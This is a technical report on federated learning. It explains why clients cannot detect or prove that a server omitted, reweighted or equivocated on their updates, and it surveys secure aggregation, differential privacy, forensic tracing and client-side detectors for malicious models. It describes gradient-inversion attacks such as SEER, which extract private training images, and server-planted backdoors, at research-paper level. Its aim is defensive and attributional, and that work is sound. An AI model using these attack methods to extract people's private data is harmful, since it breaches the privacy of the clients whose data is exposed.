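# Why clients cannot see server-side manipulation in federated learning, and what would make it attributable

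## Federated learning and the role of the server

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends back only the change to the model, called an update. A server combines the updates and distributes the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. What people type is useful for training a model that predicts the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages that nobody should copy into a data centre. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the method for records that they cannot simply pool. McMahan and colleagues conceded that clients would still have to place some trust in the server, which matters because clients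 cannot see what the server does.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. First, the server selects a group of clients, called the cohort. The cohort downloads the current model and a program for training it. Each client runs the program on its own data. The server collects and combines the clients' updates. Finally, it applies the combined update to the model, and the next round starts from the updated model.

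In federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, the last two steps come down to one line:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here wₜ is the model at the start of round t, represented as a long list of numbers (the parameters), and wₜ₊₁ is the model at the end of the round. Client k holds nₖ training examples, and the whole cohort holds n. Δₖ is client k's update, which is its model after local training minus wₜ. Σ is a sum over all clients in the cohort. The new model is therefore the old model plus an average of the updates, weighted by the number of examples each client holds. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the clients' locally trained models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one.

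In a toy example, three hospitals, A, B and C, train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.00, on 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patient records respectively. Local training produces updates of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. The mean, weighted by record count, is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the new parameter is 2.04. If the server had left out hospital C, the weights of A and B would have been 0.25 and 0.75, the mean −0.05, and the new parameter 1.95.

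Real training repeats this process many times. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical phone application takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

### Phones and institutions

The literature separates two settings, "cross-device" and "cross-silo", and a client's position differs a good deal between them.

In the cross-device setting, the clients are a million to billions of phones, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in each round. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a given model. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. For its keyboard, Gboard, Google both runs the server and writes the software on the phone. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a phone's owner could inspect the program on the device with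 substantial effort, but could not verify what Google's server ran. The paper describes a replacement, already in use for Gboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data and the training happens on the server side, inside trusted execution environments (hardware-protected areas of a processor).

In the cross-silo setting, the clients are institutions, typically between two and a hundred. They have lasting identities, can take part in every round and can keep records between rounds. Who runs the server varies. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, describe an outside contractor that coordinates the training and has no long-term stake in the model. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects. Every deployment had a single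 trusted coordinator, but in most cases this was a client that led the consortium, sometimes sharing the work with a platform company. The sample is small, but it is better evidence of common practice than the opening premise of a technical paper. Neither arrangement removes the risk of manipulation, because a contractor loses little if the model turns out badly, and a lead client has its own data in the cohort and its own interests among the partners. Kuo and colleagues report that these projects rely on legal contracts, which give a wronged client a means of retaliation but no technical defence.

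### What the server decides

The server decides much of what the averaging formula leaves open, including which clients are in the cohort. Avent and colleagues point out that clients have to trust the server to choose fairly, since a dishonest one could fill the cohort with fake clients or favour devices it had already compromised.

The server also decides which of the returned updates to use, and it can have honest reasons for leaving some out. Phones lose their connection or finish late, and a server may stop waiting once enough of them have reported. A client may also send a corrupted update to damage the model. To guard against this, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule under which the server compares the direction of each update with that of the group and excludes the outliers. Excluding an update becomes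 misconduct when the declared rule did not call for it. This report uses "omission" to mean leaving out an update without disclosing it.

The formula sets each client's weight at nₖ / n, but the server applies the weights and could count one client double and another at a tenth. The server also chooses the combining rule. Some systems replace the mean with the median of each parameter, or with a mean that ignores extreme values. The server often processes the combined update further, and may pass it through a second algorithm that sets the size and direction of the actual step. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a white paper on the keyboard, also mentions compression and quality checks before the final model reaches users.

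Last, the server sends each client the model and the training program. Client phones can communicate with one another only through the server, so it could send them different models and present them as the same one, which is called equivocation.

Lesaignoux and colleagues assume that a deviating server can publish a result that does not follow from the updates, tamper with the scores that decide which clients are included, or omit, reweight and replace updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026), another proposal for verifiable training, adds that the server can return incorrect models to the clients. Security researchers call a server that departs from the procedure malicious. An "honest-but-curious" server follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Many privacy guarantees hold only against an honest-but-curious server.

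### What a server might gain

Private data is the obvious target, because updates carry traces of the data used to compute them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of common word-prediction models, in which some parameters each belong to one word and change only if that word occurs in the client's data. Anyone who sees which of these parameters changed can tell which words the phone's owner typed. A malicious server can make the updates reveal more by altering the model before sending it out. *No More Guessing* (2026), which develops an attack of this type, assumes that clients apply whatever model they receive without verifying it.

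Qin and colleagues suggest two commercial motives. A contractor might sabotage some institutions' updates to favour their rivals, or skip updates to save computation. Saving computation seems the weaker motive when the server only averages updates, since addition takes little computation compared with training. The motive is stronger when the server must compare updates or run heavy cryptography on them.

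A server might also want to bias the model's predictions or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger that only the attacker knows. *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), cites a theoretical result that an untrusted trainer can plant backdoors in a model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one.

These motives come from threat models, the assumptions researchers make about an attacker before designing a defence. The motives are reasons a server might cheat, but they don't indicate how often servers do.

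### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update, which blocks the easiest way to get private data. The server can still compute the weighted mean, because that requires only the sum of the weighted updates and the total number of records. In the hospital example, each hospital multiplies its update by its number of records, which gives 400 for A, −600 for B and 600 for C. These add up to 400, and 400 divided by 10,000 records is 0.04, as before.

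To hide the three numbers, each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random mask. One hospital adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it. Suppose A and B agree on 750, A and C on 210, and B and C on 480.

| Hospital | Update × records | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | +750 +210 | 1,360 |
| B | −600 | −750 +480 | −870 |
| C | 600 | −210 −480 | −90 |
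| Sum | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The server sees only the last column. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. In the actual protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, and each mask is equally likely to be any number in the range, so any single masked number looks random.

The masks don't fully cancel when a phone drops out. If C disappears before sending its number, the server adds 1,360 and −870 and gets 490, when the true sum for A and B is −200. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have the clients give one another shares of their secrets, so that the remaining clients can help the server reconstruct and remove C's masks. But a server could then receive C's number, falsely claim that C had dropped out, and remove the masks from that number. To prevent this, each client also adds a second mask. The remaining clients help remove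 either a client's pairwise masks or its second mask, and an honest client never releases its shares of both. The work required grows with the number of pairs, and *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version that pairs each client with only a few neighbours.

The server can defeat this protection by creating fake clients. If it invented B and C, it knows their values of −600 and 600 and can subtract them from the total to get A's 400. In 2024, Daly and colleagues still considered a robust and scalable defence against this an open problem. Clients that have no independent way to identify one another must also exchange their keys through the server, which could impersonate each of them to the others. Secure aggregation protects only secrecy. As Qin and colleagues stress, a server that has correctly learned the sum of 400 can still publish a model computed from some other number.

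Differential privacy deals with a different leak, the information about a client that remains in the sum or in the finished model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

where P stands for probability, and D and D′ are two collections of data that differ only in the presence of one client's records. With small ε and δ, the result comes out nearly the same whether or not that client took part. The usual method is to cap the size of each update and add random noise to the sum. Daly and colleagues report values of ε between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard language models. At the lower end, one client's presence can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of about 2.7, apart from the tiny δ; at the upper end the formal bound is very loose. The guarantee also presupposes that the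 server really adds the noise. Unlike the masks, the noise does not cancel, so even an honest server's model departs a little from the exact mean.

### Detection, contestability and attribution

Proposals for making a server follow its rules use a few cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file, but nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A commitment is a short value that fixes data without revealing them, so its author can reveal the data later but cannot change them.

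What such tools must achieve depends on whom the client needs to convince. Detection means the client has good reason to believe the server misbehaved. Contestability means the client can show a third party evidence of the misbehavior, and the third party can check it. Attribution means the evidence also shows which party broke the rules.

Suppose a customer orders a watch by post and the parcel feels too light. The customer has good reason to think the watch is gone, but the insurer has only the customer's word for it. If the posting receipt gives the weight as 900 grams, and a clerk weighs the sealed parcel at 300 grams before the customer accepts it, the insurer can check both figures and the customer has a case. But the two figures don't show whether the watch vanished at the first depot, in the van or at the local office. Showing which firm had the parcel when the watch vanished would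 require a signed weight at every handover.

Federated learning usually gives a client less evidence than a posting receipt would. Rizzini and colleagues observe that projects judge their training mainly by outcomes such as accuracy, which do little to settle disputes between organisations that distrust one another. They ask for portable evidence and sort evidence by who can check it: the server, the clients, an appointed auditor or the public. A test that works only with a client's private data may convince only that client. If a hospital finds no sign of its update in the new model, its partners can ask whether the server dropped the update, the network lost it, or the hospital's own computer never sent it. A receipt signed by the server and containing a hash of the update would at least rule out the last two.

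## What a client sees of a round, and what it cannot tell from it

After a round, a client has the model and training program that the server sent, its own data, the update it computed, and a record of when it sent and received messages. The server may also have told the client how many clients were in the cohort and how their updates are combined. Under secure aggregation, the client also learns which clients supposedly dropped out, because it has to help remove their masks. The server supplies that list too, and some of the clients on it may be fake.

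A client can't see the other clients' updates, which of them the server used, what weights it gave them, or what model the other clients received. It can't see the server's code either, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge for the system Google used before it moved training into protected hardware.

A client may not receive the new model either. A hospital that takes part in every round receives it at the start of the next one, but a phone that the server never selects again receives only the finished model, perhaps hundreds of rounds later and after compression. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that a client returning after a gap could mistake the changes made by ordinary training for tampering. The paper's detectors still worked when 30% of the clients took part in each round, but they look for attacks in which the server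 manipulates the model to extract private data. Those attacks have side effects that a client can measure, whereas a server that leaves one update out of an average still sends out an ordinary average.

A client can establish very little about a round, even if it receives both the old and the new model and knows the number of clients and the combining rule.

### An honest explanation always exists

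Let n clients have equal weight. Client i holds the old model w, its own update uᵢ and the new model w*. If the server was honest, w* is w plus the mean of the n updates. Multiplying the change by n and subtracting the client's own update gives

sum of the other n − 1 updates = n(w* − w) − uᵢ

The client can compute the right-hand side exactly, which is the total the other clients' updates must add up to, but it has never seen those updates. Whatever model the server sends, some set of updates adds up to the required total, and an honest server that received them would have sent the same model. The client therefore can't rule out that the server was honest. This is true for any number of parameters, because the equation applies to each one separately.

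Suppose four clients train a model with one parameter. The first client sends an update of 0.8, and the others send 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. An honest server raises the parameter by 1.2 / 4 = 0.30. A server that drops the first client's update averages the other three and raises the parameter by 0.4 / 3 = 0.133. When the first client sees the 0.133 increase, it can calculate that, if the server was honest, the other three updates add up to 4 × 0.133 − 0.8 = −0.267. Ordinary updates such as 0.1, −0.1 and −0.267 have that sum, so the client cannot tell from this result that the server dropped its update.

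A client that cannot prove manipulation may still have good grounds to suspect it. A hospital that knows its partners treat similar patients will find it strange if their updates seem to cancel its own round after round. Each round adds a new equation but also a new set of unknowns, so these coincidences never rule out an honest explanation, though they can make it hard to believe. A client can also design its update to make an honest explanation implausible, which is the idea behind planted signals.

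A third party has only the client's word that the update was 0.8, so the client may detect manipulation but has no evidence to contest the result.

### What a size limit adds

Many systems cap the size of each update, either to limit the damage a hostile client can do or as the first step of differential privacy. If every update has size at most C, the other n − 1 updates can't add up to more than (n − 1)C, which gives the client a real check:

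‖n(w* − w) − uᵢ‖ ≤ (n − 1)C

The bars stand for the norm, or length, of a list of numbers. For a single number, the norm is the number without its sign. If the inequality fails, no honest server could have produced the model from updates within the cap.

In the example, let C be 1. The other three updates then sum to something between −3 and 3, so the change in the parameter must lie between (0.8 − 3) / 4 = −0.55 and (0.8 + 3) / 4 = 0.95. The suspicious 0.133 is well within this range. The check detects an omission only if the mean of the other three clients' updates is below −0.55 or above 0.95.

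Larger cohorts make manipulation harder for a client to detect. With C = 1, the cap alone confines the change to between −1 and 1. Knowing its own update lets the client exclude a quarter of that range when there are four clients, but only a thousandth when there are a thousand. Omitting a client also has less effect in a larger cohort. Leaving out client i shifts the mean by the difference between uᵢ and the average of the others, divided by n. With a thousand clients, the shift can't exceed 0.002.

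The check is also very loose in models with many parameters. Suppose 100 clients each send an update of length C, and the updates are at right angles to one another. The other 99 updates then have a sum of length √99 · C, or about 10C, while the check allows up to 99C, so a server could send a change many times larger than an honest one and still pass.

Clients could try pooling their updates. If the clients that sent 0.2 and −0.1 show theirs to the one that sent 0.8, it can add the three to get 0.9. For the average of all four updates to be 0.133, the fourth client must have sent 4 × 0.133 − 0.9 ≈ −0.37, which is within the cap. So three of the four clients together still can't prove that the server dropped one of them, and pooling reveals the updates that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

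Secure aggregation also makes the cap hard to enforce, since the server can't measure an update it can't see. ACORN, a system discussed in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), has each client attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden update is within the cap and reveals nothing else about it. In the timings that Rizzini and colleagues collected, making the proofs took a client between 3.9 seconds a round, for a small image classifier, and 226 seconds, for a text model. ACORN doesn't give clients a comparable way to check the server.

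### More innocent explanations

So far we have assumed that the client knows the size of the cohort and that the server only averages the updates. If either assumption fails, there are more ways an honest server could produce the same result. In every row below, the client sends 0.8 and sees a change of 0.133.

| What an honest server did | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Averaged six updates, of which the other five cancelled out | (0.8 + 0) / 6 |
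| Averaged the four updates, then added half of the previous round's step of −0.333 | 0.30 − 0.167 |
| Averaged the four updates, then added privacy noise that came out at −0.167 | 0.30 − 0.167 |
| Followed a declared rule to discard the update farthest from the rest | (0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3) / 3 |

Differences in the clients' data make all such explanations easier to believe. If one hospital treats children and another mostly elderly patients, their updates may well point in opposite directions. In *Poison to Detect*, El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2026) study a server that favours one client until the model overfits that client's data, and they conclude that the favouritism looks like ordinary variation between datasets.

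The second row is an example of momentum, a common technique where each step keeps part of the previous one. Adaptive optimisers, a related family, also adjust the step for each parameter according to its history. A client might try to spot manipulation by measuring the distance between the model it sent and the one it got back. El Mestari and colleagues find that this fails completely once the server uses such methods, because the distance then depends on earlier rounds. That claim seems too strong for plain momentum. A hospital that has seen every model and knows the fraction carried over can subtract the old step and recover the mean, although a phone that takes part only once can't.

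Privacy noise is a more fundamental obstacle. It is usually drawn from a bell curve, which has no hard limits, so the size check can no longer exclude anything for certain. Differential privacy also limits what any test of the models can detect. It guarantees that training without a client would give much the same result, and a server that leaves a client out of every round but otherwise follows the procedure is training without it. A test that wrongly accuses an honest server 5% of the time can therefore catch the omission at most e^ε × 5% of the time, plus the tiny δ. For the Gboard model with the strongest guarantee, where ε was 0.994, that comes to about 13.5%. For the model with the weakest, where ε was 13.69, the formula gives more than 100% and so sets no limit. A strong privacy guarantee thus prevents even the client from reliably telling from the models whether the server used its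 data, but it doesn't affect other evidence, such as signed receipts.

The last row of the table is the most awkward for an accuser, because the server did leave the client out and was right to. The client could check this if it knew the rule and had the other clients' updates, but a server may have a good reason to keep the rule secret. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines hostile clients that tailor their updates to get past a particular rule. They can't do this if they don't know the rule, though they might identify a fixed one by trial and error. The paper therefore has the server draw a rule at random in each round from a secret list. Its analysis shows that attackers can then expect only the average damage over the possible rules, rather than the worst case.

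This is a sensible defence, but it also gives a dishonest server an excuse for almost any omission. The server could remove much of the conflict by committing to its random choices before training and revealing them afterwards, when attackers can no longer use them against that model. But Zhao and colleagues' defence depends on the list staying secret, so a server that wanted to reuse it in the next project would have a reason to refuse to reveal it.

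### Why an honest server cannot clear itself

A server that kept individual updates could answer an accusation by giving them to an auditor, who would ask the four clients to confirm them and then compute the mean. Under secure aggregation, the server never had the updates. In the previous section's hospital example, it received the masked numbers 1,360, −870 and −90, which add up to 400. An auditor can repeat the addition, but unless each hospital signed its number, the server could have made up any three numbers with the same total.

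The server also has little information about the quality of the updates it added up. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes how privacy conflicts with filtering, because a server that can't inspect updates has trouble detecting harmful ones. If the model goes wrong, such a server can't show that a client's bad update was the cause.

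Both sides of a dispute may therefore be unable to prove their claims. "Forensic opacity" is a convenient, though not established, term for the absence of evidence from which an outsider could reconstruct what the server did.

A client can't tell from the model how the server produced it. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) deals with a related problem, where people ask a server to delete their data from a model and want to know whether it did. A dishonest server can forge a model that was never trained on the disputed data but is statistically indistinguishable from the one in question. Auditors who compare models, or look for traces of the data in them, then can't tell whether the server deleted anything. Different training histories can produce the same final numbers, which is also why the client in the example can't interpret its 0.133.

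### Forensic tools mostly serve the server

Researchers have built tools for finding out who corrupted a shared model, but nearly all of them assume that the culprit is a client and the investigator is the server. FLForensics, by Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, is a good example. The method starts after someone has found a backdoor in a finished model, such as a small mark that makes the model mislabel any picture containing it. During training, the server stored the model and the clients' updates at selected rounds, called checkpoints. It now goes back through them and gives each client i an influence score:

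sᵢ = −Σ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Here x is the mislabelled input, y is the wrong label, wₜ is the model at checkpoint t, gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is client i's update and αₜ is the server's step size. The loss ℓ is low when the model confidently gives x the label y, and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The dot is a dot product, which means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A client whose updates pushed the model towards the wrong label gets a positive score.

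Some innocent clients also get a high first score. If the wrong label is "cat", a client with many genuine cat pictures pushes the model towards "cat" for all inputs. The server computes a second score, using the same label and an input without the mark. Clients with many cat pictures score high on both, while attackers score high only on the first. The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores. It accuses a group if the group's average first score is positive and its second score is low relative to the first.

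Jia and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, with 100 clients, 20 of them attackers by default, and report that it traced the attackers accurately. But they assume nobody has compromised the server. A client can't run the method because it doesn't have the other clients' updates, and a dishonest server could edit the checkpoints before running it.

The method also cannot identify the server as the culprit. It flags a suspect group as responsible when the ratio of the group's second score to its first is no higher than the ratio for all suspect groups combined. At least one group must meet that condition, just as at least one pupil must score no higher than the class average. If the server planted the backdoor and some group of honest clients had a positive average score, the method would flag honest clients. This is acceptable in a tool meant for honest servers, but it makes the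 result useless as evidence in a dispute with the server.

Other tools also focus on clients. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes in passing that forensic work on federated learning tries to identify malicious clients and typically assumes that someone stored the updates during training. *ProToken* (2026) traces a language model's answer to the clients whose training contributed to it, with an average accuracy of 98.62%, and lists detecting malicious clients among its uses.

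Secure aggregation blocks FLForensics, which needs to read individual updates. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) works around this for a different purpose, which is to identify clients that trained on documents they had no licence to use. The documents' owner has hidden a statistical watermark in them. The server requests the summed updates of many random groups of clients, some with the suspect and some without, and subtracts the average of the second set from the average of the first. The other clients' updates roughly cancel, leaving a noisy estimate of the suspect's update, which the document owner tests for the watermark. In the paper's experiments, the method identified every offending client within five rounds and accused no innocent one. It works because the server decides which sums to request, whereas a client can't request any.

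Watermarks can also give clients evidence, which few other tools do. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) considers clients that mark their own training data so that they can later show it contributed to the model. But the paper observes that an adversarial server has no incentive to preserve the mark, and its attack model lets the server switch to another combining rule. A client can show that the server used its data if the mark survives, but otherwise it cannot tell whether the server omitted its contribution or there is an innocent explanation.

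### The absence of known cases

A web search and a news search found no documented case of an operator caught manipulating aggregation in a production system, but two searches can't establish that none exists. Even a thorough search would reveal little about how often manipulation occurs, because a case becomes public only if someone notices it, can support the accusation and chooses to publish it. The client in the example could not support an accusation, and quite possibly would not notice the manipulation at all.

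Suppose, for illustration, that 50 servers had cheated and that each case had a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Partners in a hospital consortium would also have reason to settle a dispute quietly under their contract. Because a disgruntled employee could expose an operator even when clients lack the evidence to do so, the absence of public cases is some evidence against cheating, but it is weak.

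Researchers haven't looked very hard at server-side manipulation either. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, examines how dangerous poisoning attacks are to production systems, but the attackers it considers are compromised clients.

### Three claims that would fill the gap

Rizzini and colleagues divide what a server would have to prove into three claims. Correct admission means the set of updates the server used is the one the declared rule selects. Correct aggregation means the new model follows from exactly those updates under the declared rule. Non-equivocation means that if the server shows different results to different parties, someone can detect it. They examined 13 systems for verifiable federated learning, all based on zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware, and counted how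 many address each claim. They also rated how easy each claim is to implement, with 5 as the easiest, and say these ratings are subjective.

| Claim | What it would establish in the four-client example | Systems out of 13 | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct admission | The rule called for all four updates, and the server used all four | 2 | 4.5 |
| Correct aggregation | The new model is the mean of the updates in the set the server declared | 10 | 2 |
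| Non-equivocation | The server can't give the four clients different results undetected | 3 | 5 |

Most of the work has thus gone into the hardest claim, which on its own would not help the client in the example. The server dropped that client's update, correctly computed the mean of the other three, and could prove that the mean was correct. The client can't show that there should have been four updates without correct admission. The server could also show this client one list of updates and its partners another, unless there is non-equivocation.

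The figure of 2 for correct admission somewhat understates the protection against omission, since the survey credits six systems with making it harder to drop updates selectively. In one of them, zkFL, each client publishes a commitment to its update, and the server's proof has to refer to all the commitments it used, so a client can check whether its own is missing. This protects clients that check, but it doesn't prove that the server applied the admission rule correctly to everyone.

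Only two of the 13 systems appear under all three claims in the survey's comparison of overhead. One has several blockchain nodes combine the updates in trusted hardware and agree on the result. The other, VerifiableFL, relies on a kind of protected environment that no commodity hardware yet provides, according to the survey.

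## Inspecting the model the server sends

A client can examine a model before training on it, without help from the server. This is worthwhile because a malicious server can modify the model so that the client's update reveals the data used to compute it.

Averaging normally gives the data some protection. A client trains on batches of examples. For each example, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the loss would respond to a change in each of the network's weights. It then updates the model using the average gradient over the batch. In some layers, the gradient for a single example is a scaled copy of the layer's input, so anyone who saw the gradient could recover that input. An average over 64 pictures is much harder to read because it mixes the inputs from all of them.

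An honest-but-curious server can try to separate the pictures without changing the model. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) studies attacks of this type, which a client cannot detect by inspecting the model. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) observe that in realistic conditions such attacks work only on small batches without secure aggregation. To attack larger batches or securely aggregated updates, a server has to tamper with the model, which can leave traces.

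### Added layers, hand-set weights and learned weights

The crudest attacks add a layer at the front of the network, where it receives the raw pictures, and use it to keep the pictures separate in the update. A client that knows the agreed architecture can see the extra layer. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Hear No Evil* that the client may not need to look. The server can send the weights as a file, and the client can load them into a network built from its own definition. If the file includes weights for a layer that this network doesn't have, the standard loading functions in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow either stop with an error or ignore the extra weights, so the attack fails. But a phone that runs whatever training program the server supplies has no definition of its own, and would build the extra layer along with the rest.

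Other attacks keep the architecture and overwrite the weights by hand. The early layers of an image network use filters to pick out features such as edges, discarding much of the rest. A server can set these filters to pass the picture unchanged to a later layer, from which the server can recover it. Garov and colleagues calculate that this requires changing about 98% of the weights in ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. To detect the change, they propose dividing the largest entry in each first-layer filter by the sum of the others, ignoring signs. This ratio was below 0.3 in all the ordinarily trained networks they measured. In a pass-through filter, it is infinite because all the other entries are zero. The comparable attack on language models switches off the attention layers, which normally mix information between words, and a client can also see this in the weights.

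Garov and colleagues then built an attack, SEER, to avoid such traces. The server trains the model together with a secret decoder, using data that resembles the clients', until the decoder can cancel out all but one picture in an averaged update. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so they contain no simple pattern. In tests on small colour pictures, SEER recovered a good copy of one picture from 87% to 99% of batches, even when a batch held 512 pictures. With secure aggregation over four or eight clients, it still succeeded in 41% to 61% of cases.

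### When one example dominates

Garov and colleagues also proposed a test that looks at gradients instead of weights. It targets attacks that silence every example in a batch except one, so that the average is no longer much of an average. The disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, or D-SNR, is

D-SNR = max over layers W of [ maxᵢ ‖gᵢ(W)‖ / ( Σᵢ ‖gᵢ(W)‖ − maxᵢ ‖gᵢ(W)‖ ) ]

Here gᵢ(W) is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the weights W of one layer. For each layer, the client divides the length of the longest gradient by the sum of the lengths of the others, then keeps the largest ratio across layers. At a ratio of 1, one example's gradient is as long as all the others combined. If four examples have gradients of length 6, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6 / 3 = 2. If 64 examples have gradients of equal length, it is 1 / 63, or about 0.016.

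The ratio works well against the attacks it was meant for. Garov and colleagues ran an earlier attack of this kind at several strengths. At the strongest, it recovered an image from 77% of batches, but it both succeeded and escaped detection by D-SNR and a filter check in only 4%. SEER succeeded in 90% of batches and escaped detection every time, because only the secret decoder separates the examples, so no gradient stands out to the client.

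Wang and Li found that D-SNR can also miss a much cruder manipulation. They ran an added-layer attack on ResNet-18 and computed the ratio for each layer. The average was 0.0183 before the attack and 0.0181 after it, and the highest value fell from 0.0267 to 0.0246, all far below the alarm level of 1. Anyone who looked at the added layer would still have noticed something odd, because all its neurons had the same weights.

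Wang and Li offer two possible reasons. One is that the attack separates many pictures at once, so no single one dominates. The other is that the calculation left out the added layer, in which case the test is weak evidence about D-SNR itself. Garov and colleagues also never proposed D-SNR for attacks of this kind, which they expected clients to catch from the architecture and the weights. Still, the result shows that a client shouldn't rely on D-SNR alone.

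### Can an attack be both effective and hidden?

Wang and Li argue that in realistic training, a server can't manipulate the model effectively without clients being able to notice. Added layers fail to load, hand-set weights leave detectable patterns, and learned weights such as SEER's work well only under conditions that practical systems rarely meet.

One of these conditions is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread across the whole batch. It makes the processing of each picture depend on the others, which lets SEER single out, say, the brightest picture in any batch. Many modern networks use other kinds of normalisation that treat each picture separately, and federated learning often avoids batch normalisation because clients' data differ. Without it, the server has to fix a threshold in advance and hope that exactly one picture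 passes. If each of B pictures passes with probability 1/B, the chance of exactly one is

B × (1/B) × (1 − 1/B)^(B−1) = (1 − 1/B)^(B−1)

The chance of isolating a single picture is about 37% for a batch of 64 and stays close to that for larger batches. With batch normalisation, SEER did so in more than 90% of cases.

Wang and Li conclude that changing the normalisation makes SEER ineffective, but their formula doesn't support so strong a claim. A server that could extract a patient's scan from a third of all batches would still be a serious threat. The formula doesn't show whether SEER could reach 37% without batch normalisation.

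The other condition is that the client takes a single training step before replying, whereas clients in federated averaging usually take many. Each step moves the weights away from the values the server chose and towards values that suit the client's own goal, such as classifying pictures correctly. Wang and Li cite Garov and colleagues' finding that SEER already weakens considerably after five rounds of one step each.

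Later work partly supports this argument. Two attack papers from 2026, *No More Guessing* and *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, still assume a single local step. But *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering images after several passes over a client's data, with batches of eight and no added layers. The attack uses hand-set weights, which a client might well spot, although the defences tested didn't include a client-side detector. Several local steps therefore make extraction harder but don't rule it out.

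A client usually knows which normalisation its network uses and how many steps it takes, so it can judge how far Wang and Li's argument applies. Their paper also proposes a detector for clients that want more assurance. The client takes five trial steps on 128 of its examples and watches for abrupt changes in the statistics of the most vulnerable layers. This takes less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The paper's tables give detection results for only one attack, a hand-set one that D-SNR also catches.

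### Comparing the new model with the old one

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, is the broadest test so far. It covers four attacks whose inventors had presented them as hard to notice. Two use hand-set weights in existing layers. The other two, SEER and Geminio, use learned weights. Geminio lets the server describe in ordinary language which data to recover, such as pictures of faces or weapons.

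The paper's main idea is that a client needn't judge a new model in isolation. If it has kept the model it trained the last time it took part, it can run both on its own examples and compare them. A model built to extract data has to behave unusually on that data. When the server substituted a model from SEER or Geminio at round 150 of a test, accuracy on the victim's examples collapsed. The client runs three detectors:

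| Detector | Warning signs | Main target | Time for ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight structure | Neurons that duplicate one another, few distinct weight values, constants in a regular sequence | Hand-set weights | 0.16 s |
| Loss | Some examples fit far worse than before, or the losses vary much more | Learned weights, especially Geminio | 1.4 s |
| Gradient | Gradients much shorter and more uniform than before | SEER | 10.5 s |

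The weight-structure detector needs only the new model. One of its scores, for a layer with n neurons and d inputs, is

R = rank(W) / min(n, d)

where the rank is the number of neurons whose weights aren't combinations of the others'. In normal training each neuron learns something different, so R should be close to 1, and the standard setting raises an alarm below 0.8. If a server gives 128 neurons identical weights, the rank is 1 and R is at most 1 / 128 when the layer has at least that many inputs. The loss and gradient detectors each combine several checks and raise an alarm only if at least two fail.

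Carletti and colleagues simulated training with 10 clients for 200 rounds and with 100 clients for 100 rounds, dividing standard image datasets unevenly among the clients. The server behaved honestly except in a few rounds, when it sent a manipulated model to selected victims and the normal one to everyone else. Clients could also have caught this by comparing the models they received. They ran each of 22 combinations of attack, network, data and number of clients ten times.

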